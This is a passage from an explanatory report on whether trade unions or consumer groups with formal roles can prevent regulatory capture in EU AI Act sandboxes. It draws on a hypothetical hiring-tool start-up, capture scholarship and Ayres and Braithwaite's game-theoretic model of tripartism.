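# Can Third-Party Public Interest Participants Prevent Capture in AI Regulatory Sandboxes?

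## What an AI regulatory sandbox is and why capture is feared

An AI regulatory sandbox is a time-limited scheme in which a company develops or tests an AI system under a regulator's supervision and guidance, normally before the system goes on sale. Companies join by choice. They get advice from the officials who enforce the rules, and the officials get an early look at a technology they have to regulate. Most of this happens in confidence. The people the system will later affect, such as job applicants, patients or borrowers, usually have no part in it.

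Close contact between officials and companies makes a sandbox useful, but it also raises the fear that officials who work beside a company for months will come to see its product, and the law, as the company does. One proposed remedy is to give an outside group, such as a trade union or consumer organisation, a formal role in the sandbox. People disagree about whether this would help.

### From British finance to the EU AI Act

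Mark Walport, the UK government's chief scientific adviser, proposed regulatory sandboxes in 2015, modelling them on clinical trials of medicines. In 2016 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, opened the first one, for financial technology. According to Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, the scheme arose because new digital products fitted badly into rules that weren't designed for them. The FCA let selected firms try such products on a small scale while its staff watched and advised. By the early 2020s more than 70 jurisdictions had sandboxes, according to Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes*.

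Supporters point to the results for firms. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches* (2025) reports that firms that completed testing with the FCA attracted 6.6 times more investment than their peers, and that the average wait for authorisation fell by 40%. However, the FCA chose which firms to admit, and may have chosen ones that investors would have liked anyway. Neither figure measures whether customers ended up better off, and Ahern notes that there is little empirical research on whether sandboxes work.

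Article 57 of the European Union's AI Act, the 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, requires each of the 27 member states to have at least one AI regulatory sandbox, alone or jointly with others. Under the Act, providers of "high-risk" systems must meet requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Before sale, they must also put the system through a conformity assessment, which checks it against those requirements and which the provider can in some cases carry out itself. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, contains the wording now in force.

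Some financial regulators relax rules for firms in their fintech sandboxes, which came earlier, but the law continues to apply inside an EU AI sandbox. The AI Act has only a narrow exception of that kind, which permits the reuse of personal data for certain public-interest projects in fields such as health, energy and transport, so a commercial hiring tool would rarely qualify.

### One company's route through a sandbox

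A hypothetical start-up makes software that scores job applications against an employer's requirements and produces a shortlist. One of the first twelve systems in Spain's sandbox similarly checks applications against job requirements. The AI Act treats such tools as high-risk.

The start-up first applies to the regulator, describing the tool, its purpose and its stage of development. The regulator must decide within three months, using transparent and fair criteria. It can't charge small firms, except possibly for exceptional costs. In Spain's first call, the degree of innovation or technical complexity counted for 20% of the selection score. Nobody represents job applicants at this stage. The start-up may apply together with employers who will use the tool, or with "other relevant third parties", but it picks those partners itself.

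The start-up and the competent authority then negotiate a sandbox plan, which sets out what they will test, for how long and with what safeguards. The start-up has to disclose what data it trained the tool on, how the scoring works and where the tool has gone wrong. In return, the officials explain how they read the law. Suppose the tool scores women with career breaks a little lower than men with the same qualifications. How large a gap is tolerable, and which comparison is the right one, are hardly technical questions. The Act leaves them to the start-up and the competent authority, with the data protection authority also involved where the tool processes personal data. The women with career breaks do not take part, and neither does any union or equality group unless the authority chooses to invite one.

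The start-up then tests its tool, perhaps on old job applications whose outcomes it knows, or on live ones at a real employer. It gives the officials the results, including the bad ones. The officials look for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and comment on the company's fixes. If no fix works, they can suspend or end the test, and must then tell the AI Office, the European Commission's body for overseeing the Act.

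Job applicants first become involved during live tests, as test subjects. Article 60 of the Act, which governs real-world tests outside sandboxes, requires their informed consent in most cases, lets them withdraw without giving a reason, and requires that users be able to reverse or disregard the tool's output. A sandbox plan must include the testing plan from that article where applicable. Consent protects applicants from being tested without their knowledge, but it gives them no say over what the test measures, and someone who wants a job from the employer running the test may not feel very free to refuse.

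At the end, the regulator writes an exit report on what the parties did, what resulted and what they learned. The start-up can also ask for written proof of the activities it completed successfully. The public sees the exit report only if the start-up and the regulator both agree to publish it, so an applicant rejected by the tool later may never learn what the officials knew about the tool.

After leaving the sandbox, the start-up finishes its conformity assessment and sells the tool. During testing the tool affected perhaps a few hundred people, but now it affects everyone who applies to an employer that has bought it. These applicants can sue for damage under ordinary liability law. The regulator must also publish a yearly report on its sandbox, or an abstract of one, with incidents and lessons, but it covers the scheme as a whole.

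### What the company gains

The most immediate benefit is guidance. A firm of thirty people cannot easily work out what "appropriate" human oversight means for a shortlist, and in the sandbox the enforcing authority tells it. The second benefit is documentation. The start-up can use the exit report and the written proof to help show compliance, and the bodies that check AI systems must take both "positively into account", aiming to speed up the assessment to a reasonable extent.

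The third is protection from fines. If the start-up keeps to the plan and the terms of participation, and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, no authority may fine it for infringing the AI Act. The protection extends to other laws if the authorities responsible for them actively took part in the supervision and gave guidance. The start-up is still liable for harm that the experiment does to third parties.

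Ahern stresses that a sandbox cannot certify the company's tool, and that its exit report carries no "presumption of conformity", the legal assumption of compliance that a provider earns by following harmonised standards, the EU's official technical specifications. Officials may also discover faults that the company would rather have kept private, and firms worry about showing trade secrets to an authority that deals with their competitors. Larger companies with good lawyers may well decide not to take part. So a regulator that wants many participants has to make the sandbox attractive to companies.

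### The position in December 2026

The original Act required every member state to have a sandbox running by 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, moved the deadline to 2 August 2027. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The package also delayed the high-risk rules, which now apply to hiring tools from 2 December 2027, according to the timeline in the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). If a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day, companies will have four months to use it before those rules apply, and the authority may take three of those months to answer their application.

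The amendments also allow the AI Office to run an EU-level sandbox for AI systems it supervises. These include systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). A start-up that builds its hiring tool on another company's model would normally stay with its national authority. Small and mid-sized firms would get priority in the EU sandbox. The Commission originally proposed opening it from 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm CMS. The final text permits the Office to set one up but gives no date.

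The number of national sandboxes now operating is less certain. Ahern's count, from August 2025, found only Spain's, which had received 44 applications and accepted 12 high-risk systems. Sixteen countries had published no detailed plans. Marcelin's *AI regulatory sandboxes*, an April 2026 briefing from the Parliament's research service, still relied on that count. The Future of Life Institute had listed Denmark as operational in May 2025, and the disagreement probably depends on whether one counts older national schemes not based on the AI Act. The Bundesnetzagentur's *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a page from Germany's federal network regulator, describes a simulated sandbox with two medical AI cases, which ended with a report in March 2026. Spain is the only country these sources agree on, and there may be others by now.

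Political support for regulatory sandboxes is growing faster than experience with them. *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that on 4 December 2026 the member states agreed on common principles for sandboxes in all fields, including eligibility, liability, confidential information and how a product reaches the market after testing. The recommendation is not binding, but Divissenko, in *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (2026), interprets the Commission's September proposal for it as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up.

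### Capture, and two views of the outsider

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry causes a lasting shift in regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. This can happen through bribery or because a regulator depends on a company for facts and expertise. A decision that pleases a company is not necessarily capture, since officials may have learned something true from its engineers and changed their minds for good reasons. Sandboxes are partly meant to allow this kind of learning.

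Several features of the EU scheme still raise fears of capture. Since firms can choose whether to join, and to some extent where, national sandboxes compete for them. Ahern warns that a sandbox may attract firms because it has "a reputation for regulatory capture", or at least for being easier on them. The Act also requires authorities to use their discretion "with the objective of supporting innovation", and lists faster market access among the aims of a sandbox. An official who interprets a rule in a start-up's favour is therefore partly following the law, and an observer would struggle to tell this from capture. However, the same article requires adequate mitigation of any significant risk and leaves the authority's powers to intervene intact.

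The effects can also extend beyond one company. Spain's AI agency drew on its first sandbox projects for the compliance guidelines it published in December 2025. CMS advises businesses that a sandbox lets them "shape practical guidance and influence future standards". This influence matters more while official standards are missing, and by October 2026 only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk AI had appeared. If our start-up persuades the officials that scoring applicants lower for career breaks neutrally reflects their experience, that view could end up in the advice given to every maker of hiring tools.

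So far, the fear of capture is based on the scheme's design. Twelve projects in one country are too few to show whether capture occurs.

A public interest participant is a group outside both the company and the regulator that has a formal role in the sandbox on behalf of people the AI system may affect. For the hiring tool, it might be a trade union or an anti-discrimination organisation. Buscemi and colleagues summarise advice from the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, that regulators should involve consumers and civil society early "to avoid capture". On this view, the union asks about career breaks when nobody else has a reason to, and officials take more care over a generous reading because they know a third party is listening.

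Buscemi and colleagues also expect civil society groups to ensure a sandbox's "inclusiveness and legitimacy". The opposing view is that their presence can lead to legitimation, which makes a decision more accepted without making it better. According to Ahern, critics of fintech sandboxes already complain that taking part can create a false impression of safety, and a respected outsider could strengthen that impression. In this version, the union attends two meetings, sees a summary of the results and objects to the treatment of career breaks. The officials record the objection, but the start-up launches the tool unchanged and tells employers that a union took part in the testing. The union then finds it harder to attack a product associated with its name.

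Both stories are plausible for the same union and the same tool. The outcome would depend on whether the union saw the results themselves, whether anyone had to answer its objection, whether it could take the matter to court, and who chose the union and paid its staff.

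## How a regulator can be captured during cooperative testing

Suppose the officials supervising the hiring tool come to accept its lower scores for women with career breaks. They may have done so because they learned something, as sandboxes are meant to allow, or because they heard only from the start-up on the subject for six months. An outside group can guard against capture only if it can tell these cases apart and is present where the influence occurs.

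### A test for capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a strict test for capture because they thought people alleged it far too freely. Under their definition, the industry must have deliberately and repeatedly shifted regulation in its favour. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore state a benchmark for the public interest, clearly enough that others could prove it wrong, and show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry. They should also show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

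For the hiring tool, the benchmark might be that a career break alone should never lower an applicant's score. The start-up would dispute this because it considers recent experience a qualification. Carpenter and Moss accept that any benchmark is open to argument. Anyone alleging capture would have to show that the officials adopted a looser view than the law implies, and that the start-up pushed them towards it knowing that applicants would lose out. One lenient decision would not be enough, because the definition requires a repeated pattern.

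A decision that favours the company does little by itself to prove capture, because officials may have made a mistake or the company may have benefited from a sound rule. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll's point that all regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. Evidence of motive is weak too. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, wrote to a railroad president and advised him against trying to abolish the federal railroad commission. Olney expected the commission to take the "business and railroad view of things" as it got older. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but it is only one interested observer's prediction.

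Older theories mostly described companies that wanted strict rules to keep competitors out. In a sandbox, the more likely danger is what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which companies get officials to weaken rules or apply them less strictly. They also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, from weak capture, which reduces the benefits of regulation without eliminating them. Even a weakly captured sandbox might catch faults in the hiring tool that nobody else would have found before it went on sale. An outsider could therefore do some good by reducing the start-up's influence, even if some remained.

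Shapiro (2012), in *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, would presume capture whenever an agency consistently adopts the policies that regulated companies favour, and would put the burden on the agency to defend its choices. He reasons that most US regulatory statutes aim for as much protection as is reasonable, while companies usually want less. This reasoning fits the AI Act less well, because the Act also aims to support innovation.

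The evidence an outsider would need to show capture depends on the test used. To meet Carpenter and Moss's test, a union would need evidence of what the start-up told officials in private. To raise Shapiro's presumption, the union would need only outcomes, but it would need them from many projects, and many exit reports may stay private.

### Jobs and other rewards

The economist George Stigler wrote in 1971 that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" (quoted in Shapiro). On this view, a company with a lot at stake in a rule will spend time and money to influence it, while each member of the public loses too little to organise against it. The start-up's survival may depend on its tool. A rejected applicant usually doesn't know that a career break lowered her score.

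Companies can offer politicians votes and campaign money. Shapiro notes that they can also affect unelected officials' budgets, through friendly legislators, and their later careers. In a sandbox, the inducement would most likely be a future job. An official who has spent half a year learning how hiring software works would be valuable to the companies that make it, and can realise this without receiving an offer.

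The evidence on job moves between regulators and industry is mixed. *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief by von Knebel for the Canadian AI institute Mila, cites evidence that commissioners who later join industry become more supportive of it in their last year in office. Other research suggests that companies often prefer to hire regulators who were tougher than average. *The Benefits of Capture* (Reiss, 2012) reports that Toni Makkai and John Braithwaite found only weak signs that industry ties led to capture in Australian nursing-home regulation.

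A union attending the tests would not see which officials had worked for AI companies or were talking to them about jobs. To challenge them, it would need that information, and somebody would have to act on its complaint. The Interior Department's own inspector general exposed staff at the Minerals Management Service, which then regulated offshore drilling in the US, for accepting meals, drinks and lodging from oil companies.

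### Dependence on the company's facts

Companies can mislead regulators by withholding information, but they can also send too much. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, calls the result information capture. US administrative law doesn't make participants filter what they send to an agency, so they tend to send too much. In a shorter version of the article, Wagner (2011) adds that this makes decisions hard to understand for all but the best-informed insiders.

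The start-up might submit thousands of accurate pages on its training data and the tool's performance, but put the figures for women with career breaks in a single table. Or it might test the tool on past applications from a sector where few people take long breaks. The officials could check everything they received and still miss the problem, because the start-up chose the evidence. Von Knebel warns that a regulator that uses sandboxes as a substitute for building its own expertise may even become more dependent on companies.

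To interrupt this, a union would need to see the test plan before testing began, an analyst who could notice what the plan left out, and the right to ask for another test and get an answer. Access to the files would not be enough. As Reiss points out, a group that received all the regulator's information would still have to pay somebody to process it, and paperwork that strains a government agency could easily overwhelm a charity. The right to ask the start-up ten questions might be more useful to the union than the whole file.

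### A shared outlook

Officials who are neither bribed nor misled can still come to see a problem the way the company does. Engstrom (2013) contrasts the older, material idea of capture with cultural capture, in which an industry convinces regulators to think as it does. In his chapter on cultural capture in Carpenter and Moss's book, the legal scholar James Kwak argued that regulators more readily adopt the views of people they see as members of their own group, people in their social networks, and people of higher status.

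In the hiring sandbox, the officials and engineers might talk every week for months. Perhaps the engineers call the penalty for career breaks "recency weighting", and after a while the officials do too. The phrase makes the penalty sound like a technical setting, so it becomes easier to forget that it mostly affects women. In *Regulatory Sandboxes*, a 2025 review of ten years of financial sandboxes, Allen argues that regulators who get most of their information from industry may adopt its worldview. She thinks complex technology and the relationship inside a sandbox both make this worse.

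Carpenter and Moss apply the same test to cultural capture as to any other kind, which is that companies must have deliberately set out to shape how officials think. If the engineers sincerely believed in recency weighting and were just pleasant to work with, the officials were not captured by this test, but the applicants lose just as much.

Here the outsider would need time more than documents. It would have to attend early and often, while the participants were still choosing their words and comparisons, and explain what the penalty means to someone returning to work after raising children. By the time of a hearing at the end, the officials would already have made up their minds. But months of friendly meetings could change the outsider's views too.

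### Who gets into the sandbox

Some influence occurs before testing begins. Allen points out that because companies volunteer for a sandbox, regulators learn nothing there about companies that comply without help or those that claim the law doesn't apply to them. The regulator then chooses among the applicants, and in the financial schemes she reviews, it often has few established criteria for doing so.

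If the authority admits three hiring tools, and all three makers treat steady employment as a sign of reliability, officials will hear the same opinion from three competitors and could reasonably mistake it for the consensus of the field. This can happen without lobbying, though von Knebel warns that a well-connected company might also get preferential treatment.

Companies can also choose their regulators. Carpenter and Moss describe banks that picked their markets or legal form to get the least rigorous supervisor, and they count this as a way of corroding regulation. Ahern gives a similar warning about national sandboxes with a reputation for leniency.

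An outsider can affect admissions only if it joins before the companies do. It could then suggest which kinds of system the authority should invite, comment on the selection criteria, and compare rejected applications with accepted ones. A union that joins to follow one start-up's project is too late to do any of this. It may argue well about how the start-up's tool treats career breaks, but that can't make up for the absence of a company that designed its tool to ignore career breaks.

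### The regulator's wish for success

An authority that has selected a start-up and advised it for months will probably want it to do well. Allen fears that regulators become "cheerleaders" for the companies they admit and may hesitate to share information with regulators running similar trials for other companies.

The cost of a sandbox adds to the pressure, because an agency that has spent heavily and has few participants has little reason to publicise their failures. In a 2019 report that Allen cites, almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed said they had significantly underestimated the resources their sandboxes would need. Some schemes also struggle to find participants. An international network of financial regulators invited applications to a cross-border sandbox in 2020 and received 38, but only two firms reached live testing, and there has been no second round.

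This kind of bias needs no action by the company, so it fails Carpenter and Moss's third condition for capture. In practice, the two can be hard to tell apart. The Minerals Management Service both promoted offshore drilling and policed its safety, and many people called it captured after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010. Shapiro considers it a clear case, but Reiss cites a detailed study by Christopher Carrigan that traced many of the agency's problems to its conflicting roles. The AI Act creates a milder version of this conflict by asking the same authority to support innovation and control risks.

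To counter capture, a public interest group would have to watch the authority as well as the start-up. It would want to know how the authority measures the sandbox's success, how many projects the authority has stopped, and whether anyone checks the tools after they go on sale. It would also need to publish its findings without the authority's permission, which would be hard for a group that takes part only at the authority's invitation.

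### Evidence on influence over AI rules

Most evidence about capture in AI policy concerns rulemaking rather than supervision. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews, one of them with a group, in January and February 2024. They interviewed experts in government, academia and civil society, most of them American, and contacted nobody then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed the interviewees a list of channels of influence and asked which mattered most.

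In 15 interviews, experts named agenda-setting as a way for companies to influence policy, which means steering what policymakers discuss and how they frame it. Thirteen named advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings. Ten named academic capture, in which companies influence researchers who in turn influence policymakers, and nine named information management, in which companies control what officials find out. Most interviewees did not think US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured. They mainly feared weak rules or none at all, and only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition.

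These counts reflect what well-informed observers worried about in early 2024 when given a list of possibilities. They don't measure how often influence worked, and the sample was neither random nor open to the main companies accused. Still, agenda-setting and information management resemble what could happen in a sandbox. One expert compared arguing with AI companies over technical details to arguing with the military over its own statistics. Wei and colleagues note that framing issues as technical can sideline civil society groups. A union's objection about career breaks could easily become a dispute over error rates that only the start-up can calculate.

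Wei and colleagues discuss remedies that include more technical expertise in government and civil society, research funding from outside industry, watchdogs, independent review of rules, and advisory boards or public advocates. They also want groups outside industry to take part before officials draft a proposal. Most of their interviewees doubted that transparency requirements would be enough, and many thought targeted measures against cultural capture were largely hopeless. Wei and colleagues call their suggestions preliminary and did not test them.

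More recent evidence is mostly about lobbying and its possible effects. Allen, drawing on reporting from January 2025, describes AI companies around the world warning that regulation would slow innovation and drive entrepreneurs elsewhere. In the EU, a 2024 report on competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, urged reform of the technology rules, and the Digital Omnibus later delayed the AI Act's high-risk requirements. Companies gained from the delay, and the industry had lobbied hard over the Act from the start. But the official standards that companies needed were also unfinished, which is a good reason for a delay regardless of who asked for it. Carpenter and Moss would want more evidence before calling this capture.

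Outsiders were also outnumbered in the EU expert group that wrote ethics guidelines for AI. Von Knebel reports that only four of its 52 members were ethicists. Industry representatives wanted a "positive vision", and the final text left out proposed red lines on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens. Critics accused the process of "ethics washing". The ethicists evidently didn't prevent the red lines from being dropped, and their presence may have made the result look more respectable.

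### What studies of financial sandboxes measured

In 2024, Cornelli and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements published the most prominent study of the FCA's sandbox, comparing firms that entered it with similar firms that didn't. After entry, participants raised about 15% more capital and were 50% more likely to raise any. Their survival and patenting rates also rose.

The 15% effect is much smaller than the Future of Life Institute's 6.6-fold difference, though the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. Entering the sandbox may reduce investors' uncertainty about a firm and the rules it faces. But as Allen points out, the economists also couldn't rule out that admission works as a stamp of approval, in which case firms are partly benefiting from the regulator's reputation.

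The economists cautioned that helping young firms raise capital doesn't make a sandbox good for society. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?*, published in 2026, reports critics' harsher claim that sandboxes make regulation look legitimate while doing too little about risks to the system as a whole. The critics offer no measurements, and the funding results neither support nor refute their claim.

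The closest thing to evidence on capture comes from Canada. Doug Sarro, a law professor whose work Allen discusses, studied how provincial securities regulators used sandboxes for cryptocurrency trading platforms. The regulators kept overseeing the platforms with sandbox tools long after the firms had nominally left. They also tended to act only on risks that resembled familiar ones from traditional securities or that had already harmed consumers enough to attract public attention. Sarro concluded that this lends some weight to the concern that sandboxes put innovators ahead of consumers.

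However, the regulators may have been slow just because they lacked expertise, and Sarro's findings don't establish that the platforms caused the delay. Public attention did get the regulators to act, which is encouraging for supporters of outside groups. A consumer organisation inside the scheme might have raised the alarm before people lost money.

None of the studies that Allen reviews measured capture, and there appears to be no such study of any other sandbox. A researcher could measure it fairly simply by giving the same file to officials who had never met the company and comparing their interpretation of the law with the sandbox team's. If the team's interpretation consistently favoured the company more, that would show a shift towards the company, but not whether the company had intended it or the team had simply learned more.

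### The case for closeness

Reiss objects to treating closeness between regulators and industry as a problem in itself. Companies have information that nobody else has, and are more willing to share it with a friendly regulator. Voluntary compliance is also cheaper than forced compliance and can work better. On this view, calling an agency captured ends a discussion that should be about when closeness helps or harms the public.

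The main example is aviation. Since 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has waived penalties for airlines and their staff who report safety problems, with exceptions such as criminal conduct. In 2001 it also guaranteed that it wouldn't release the reports to third parties under freedom of information law, and airlines then used the reporting programmes more. One independent scholar counted about 900,000 reports. Russell Mills, who studied the programmes for years, found a connection between the reports and the FAA's later safety orders. Fatal accidents have become extremely rare since the 1960s, though Reiss doesn't claim that voluntary reporting caused this.

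An FAA inspector apparently warned of fatigue cracks in Southwest Airlines planes as early as 2003, but nothing happened because a more senior inspector was close to the airline's management. FAA staff also told Southwest about inspections in advance. Von Knebel argues that Boeing's successful lobbying for the right to certify its own work contributed to the two 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which happened after Reiss wrote.

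Closeness to industry gave the FAA information it couldn't have got otherwise, but also led some officials to ignore information they already had. Reiss concludes that collaboration and capture differ only in degree or outcome, and that researchers have barely studied which conditions lead to each. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, whose game model is the basis of tripartism, also accept that some forms of capture can benefit society.

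Reiss also doubts that outside groups can usually solve the problem. A suitable group may not exist, or may lack the money to keep up with an industry that takes part continuously. In aviation the obvious candidate is the pilots' union, but it also wants airlines to be profitable and create jobs. A trade union in the hiring sandbox could have a similar conflict, since most of its members already have jobs and the women the tool marks down may not belong to it. An outsider can also cause delays or revive the hostility that cooperation was meant to replace.

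The aviation programme also shows a difficulty with admitting outsiders. Airlines reported more once the FAA promised to keep their reports from third parties, so a start-up that expects a union to read its files may put less in them. At Southwest, however, the FAA already had the information, and the inspector who raised the alarm needed somebody outside the local relationship to take it seriously. Given one warning about cracks, a pilots' union could have done that without seeing any of the confidential reports.

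## Tripartism: the theory of adding a third player

In *Tripartism*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1991) built a general theory around the dilemma that the FAA faced with the airlines. They argue that the conditions that allow a regulator and a company to learn to cooperate also allow the company to capture the regulator. They developed the article into a chapter of their book *Responsive Regulation* (1992).

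Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky had earlier studied 96 Australian business regulators. Agencies were less inclined to prosecute if they supervised few companies, covered a single industry, sent the same inspectors back to the same companies, or employed many inspectors from the industry. This pattern could reflect capture, but it could also reflect honest cooperation, since people who expect to meet again have good reason to treat each other well. An AI sandbox shares several of these agencies' features, since a few officials deal with a few companies for months.

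Agencies usually guard against capture by rotating staff, supervising several industries at once or giving officials less discretion. These measures interrupt the relationship between officials and firms, but they also make cooperation harder. If the authority replaced the officials in the hiring sandbox every month, they would not pick up terms like "recency weighting", but they would not learn how the tool works either. Ayres and Braithwaite propose keeping the relationship and the discretion, and adding a third party that can see how officials use them. They call this tripartism.

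### The three powers

Under tripartism, the law gives a public interest group three powers. The group and all its members can see all the information available to the regulator. The group takes part in negotiations when the regulator and the firm make deals. It also has the same standing, or legal right, as the regulator to sue or prosecute under the statute.

Ayres and Braithwaite's simplest example is safety in a unionised workplace. An elected safety representative accompanies the government inspector round the factory, attends the closing meeting, and receives the report and later correspondence. If the inspector wrongly lets the employer off, the representative can take the case further. When they wrote, most Australian states had recently reformed their safety laws along these lines. In the basic version of the theory, the state or a council of groups picks one group, which elects its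 own negotiator. Including only one group should keep the talks short and make a real conversation more likely.

In the hiring sandbox, a union with these powers would read the start-up's test results and sit in when the officials and the start-up discuss how much lower a woman with a career break may score. If the officials accepted too large a gap, the union could go to court. The powers depend on each other, because a group that can't see the results doesn't know what to object to, and a group without a seat hears about the deal only after the others have committed to it. Ayres and Braithwaite call standing a prerequisite for anyone to take the group's arguments seriously, although they expect groups with a seat to go to court only as a last resort.

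A group could also act against the regulator alone, for instance by publicly criticising officials who let cheats off. The political scientist Robert Axelrod found in simulations that compliance becomes much more stable when players also punish those who fail to punish cheats. Ayres and Braithwaite thought letting the group punish the firm directly was a more radical step that researchers had hardly analysed.

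The theory requires a group that will contest the regulator's decisions in the area the statute covers. The group can have private interests of its own, and Ayres and Braithwaite expect that most will. For example, car rental companies might be well placed to defend a law on the quality of cars, and flour millers to challenge a cosy arrangement that keeps wheat expensive.

### A game between regulator and firm

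The theory builds on a model by Scholz (1984), in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*. The firm chooses whether to comply in good faith or evade the rules. The regulator chooses whether to enforce flexibly, overlooking trivial breaches in return for real effort, or to enforce every rule to the letter. Scholz's example is air pollution, with the tons of pollution removed each year and the firm's yearly costs:

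| | Regulator is flexible | Regulator enforces every rule |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies in good faith | 100 tons, $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

The outcomes in which both sides cooperate or both fight are based on two real cases in California, though the figures are only illustrative. In the first case, the law required the firm to install a scrubber, a device that cleans exhaust gases. The firm instead changed its production process, which cut emissions more than a scrubber would have and cost less. In the second case, the firm fought a similar rule for years, then installed the smallest scrubber the law allowed and ran it at minimal efficiency. The other two outcomes are hypothetical.

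The regulator removes 25 more tons by enforcing every rule, whatever the firm does, and the firm saves $1 million by evading, whatever the regulator does. This is a prisoner's dilemma because if both do so, they end up with 75 tons removed at $3 million, when cooperating would have removed 100 tons at $2 million.

In its general form, the game has four payoffs. From highest to lowest, they are the temptation payoff (T), which a player gets for exploiting a cooperative partner; the reward (R), which both players get when both cooperate; the punishment (P), which both get when neither cooperates; and the sucker's payoff (S), which a player gets for cooperating with a partner who doesn't. Two rewards must also be worth more than one temptation payoff plus one sucker's payoff, so that steady cooperation beats taking turns exploiting each other.

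Cooperation can last if the game repeats. Both players can use tit for tat, a strategy of cooperating at first, retaliating when the other cheats, and forgiving as soon as the other cooperates again. This works only if each player gives enough weight, *d*, to the next round. That weight falls if the player is impatient or doubts there will be a next round. Axelrod showed that tit for tat is stable if *d* is greater than both (T − R)/(T − P) and (T − R)/(R − S). With T = 5, R = 4, P = 3 and S = 0 for each player, these thresholds are 0.5 and 0.25, so each must value the next round more than half as much as the present one.

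In the sandbox, the start-up cooperates by looking hard for unfair effects and fixing them, and cheats by testing the tool only where it expects good results. The authority cooperates by judging results, and over-enforces if, for example, it demands a full set of redundant tests after the start-up has fixed the problem. A start-up has more reason to behave well if it expects to deal with the authority for years than if its owners plan to sell it after the test.

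### When capture helps and when it harms

Ayres and Braithwaite model capture as a change in what the regulator cares about. The regulator maximises *a* times the firm's payoff plus (1 − *a*) times its own. It ignores the firm's interests when *a* = 0 and shares them fully when *a* = 1. The firm can raise *a* by spending on lobbying, which here includes written submissions, time spent befriending officials, and bribes.

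Suppose the firm cheats. An uncaptured regulator that tolerates this gets S, but a captured one gets *a*T + (1 − *a*)S, because it gives weight *a* to the firm's payoff. The captured regulator prefers tolerating the cheating to punishing it if this is more than P, which happens once *a* exceeds (P − S)/(T − S), or 0.6 with the numbers above.

Capture also makes the regulator less inclined to over-enforce against an honest firm. The regulator's payoff from over-enforcement is *a*S + (1 − *a*)T, because the regulator puts some weight on the firm's loss. This is less than R when *a* exceeds (T − R)/(T − S), or 0.2. A regulator with an *a* between 0.2 and 0.6 therefore treats honest firms reasonably and still punishes cheats. An official with an *a* of 0.3 wouldn't order the redundant tests but would act if the start-up had hidden the lower scores for career breaks.

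Capture can take three forms, depending on what the two sides were doing before. The totals add up both players' payoffs.

| Form of capture | Before | After | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inefficient | Both cooperate | Firm cheats, regulator tolerates it | 8 to 5 |
| Zero-sum | Both fight | Firm cheats, regulator tolerates it | 6 to 5 |
| Efficient | Both fight | Both cooperate | 6 to 8 |

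Inefficient capture is always harmful, because it destroys a relationship that worked. Zero-sum capture, despite its name, can produce a net loss or a net gain. In this example, the firm gains 2 and everyone else loses 3, but with other payoffs the firm could gain more than everyone else loses. Either way it is unfair, because firms that break the law gain an advantage over those that obey it. Ayres and Braithwaite think inefficient capture is more common, because most regulators already cooperate with firms, which leaves few conflicts for capture to end. A third of the 96 Australian agencies hadn't prosecuted anyone in three years.

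Efficient capture leaves both sides better off. The uncaptured regulator in the model counts only the harm it prevents, but the firm's costs also fall on members of society, including its owners and workers. *Overcoming Barriers to Better Regulation* (1993), a review essay on the book, explains that the firm forces the agency to consider costs it may have disregarded. In a sandbox, an official who learns that a requirement would take a thirty-person firm three months of work and protect no applicant ought to drop it. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, this wouldn't count as capture, because the regulator hasn't moved away from the public interest.

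Whether sympathy for the firm is safe depends on the payoffs. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the regulator stops punishing cheats at an *a* of 0.2 but doesn't stop over-enforcing until 0.4. Any official sympathetic enough to stop over-enforcing would therefore also let cheats go unpunished. These payoffs could describe an authority that gains little by fighting, perhaps because its cases are slow and its penalties weak. Ayres and Braithwaite recommend an *a* of up to 0.5, at which the regulator weighs both sides equally. That is safe only if 2P is greater than T + S. They think this is likely in many areas of regulation, but here 2P is 2 and T + S is 5.

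They also want agencies to build a culture in which colleagues disapprove of officials who harass honest firms or sell out to cheats. If this worked, officials would be more open to good arguments from firms but no softer on cheating.

### Adding groups to the game

Tripartism adds *N* public interest groups, each with the payoffs of an uncaptured regulator and the power to enforce the law itself. If the regulator tolerates cheating, any group can sue, so the firm has to win over the regulator and every group. If the firm loses *L* per round by winning over one player, its total loss rises from *L* to (*N* + 1)*L*, while its gain from cheating stays the same.

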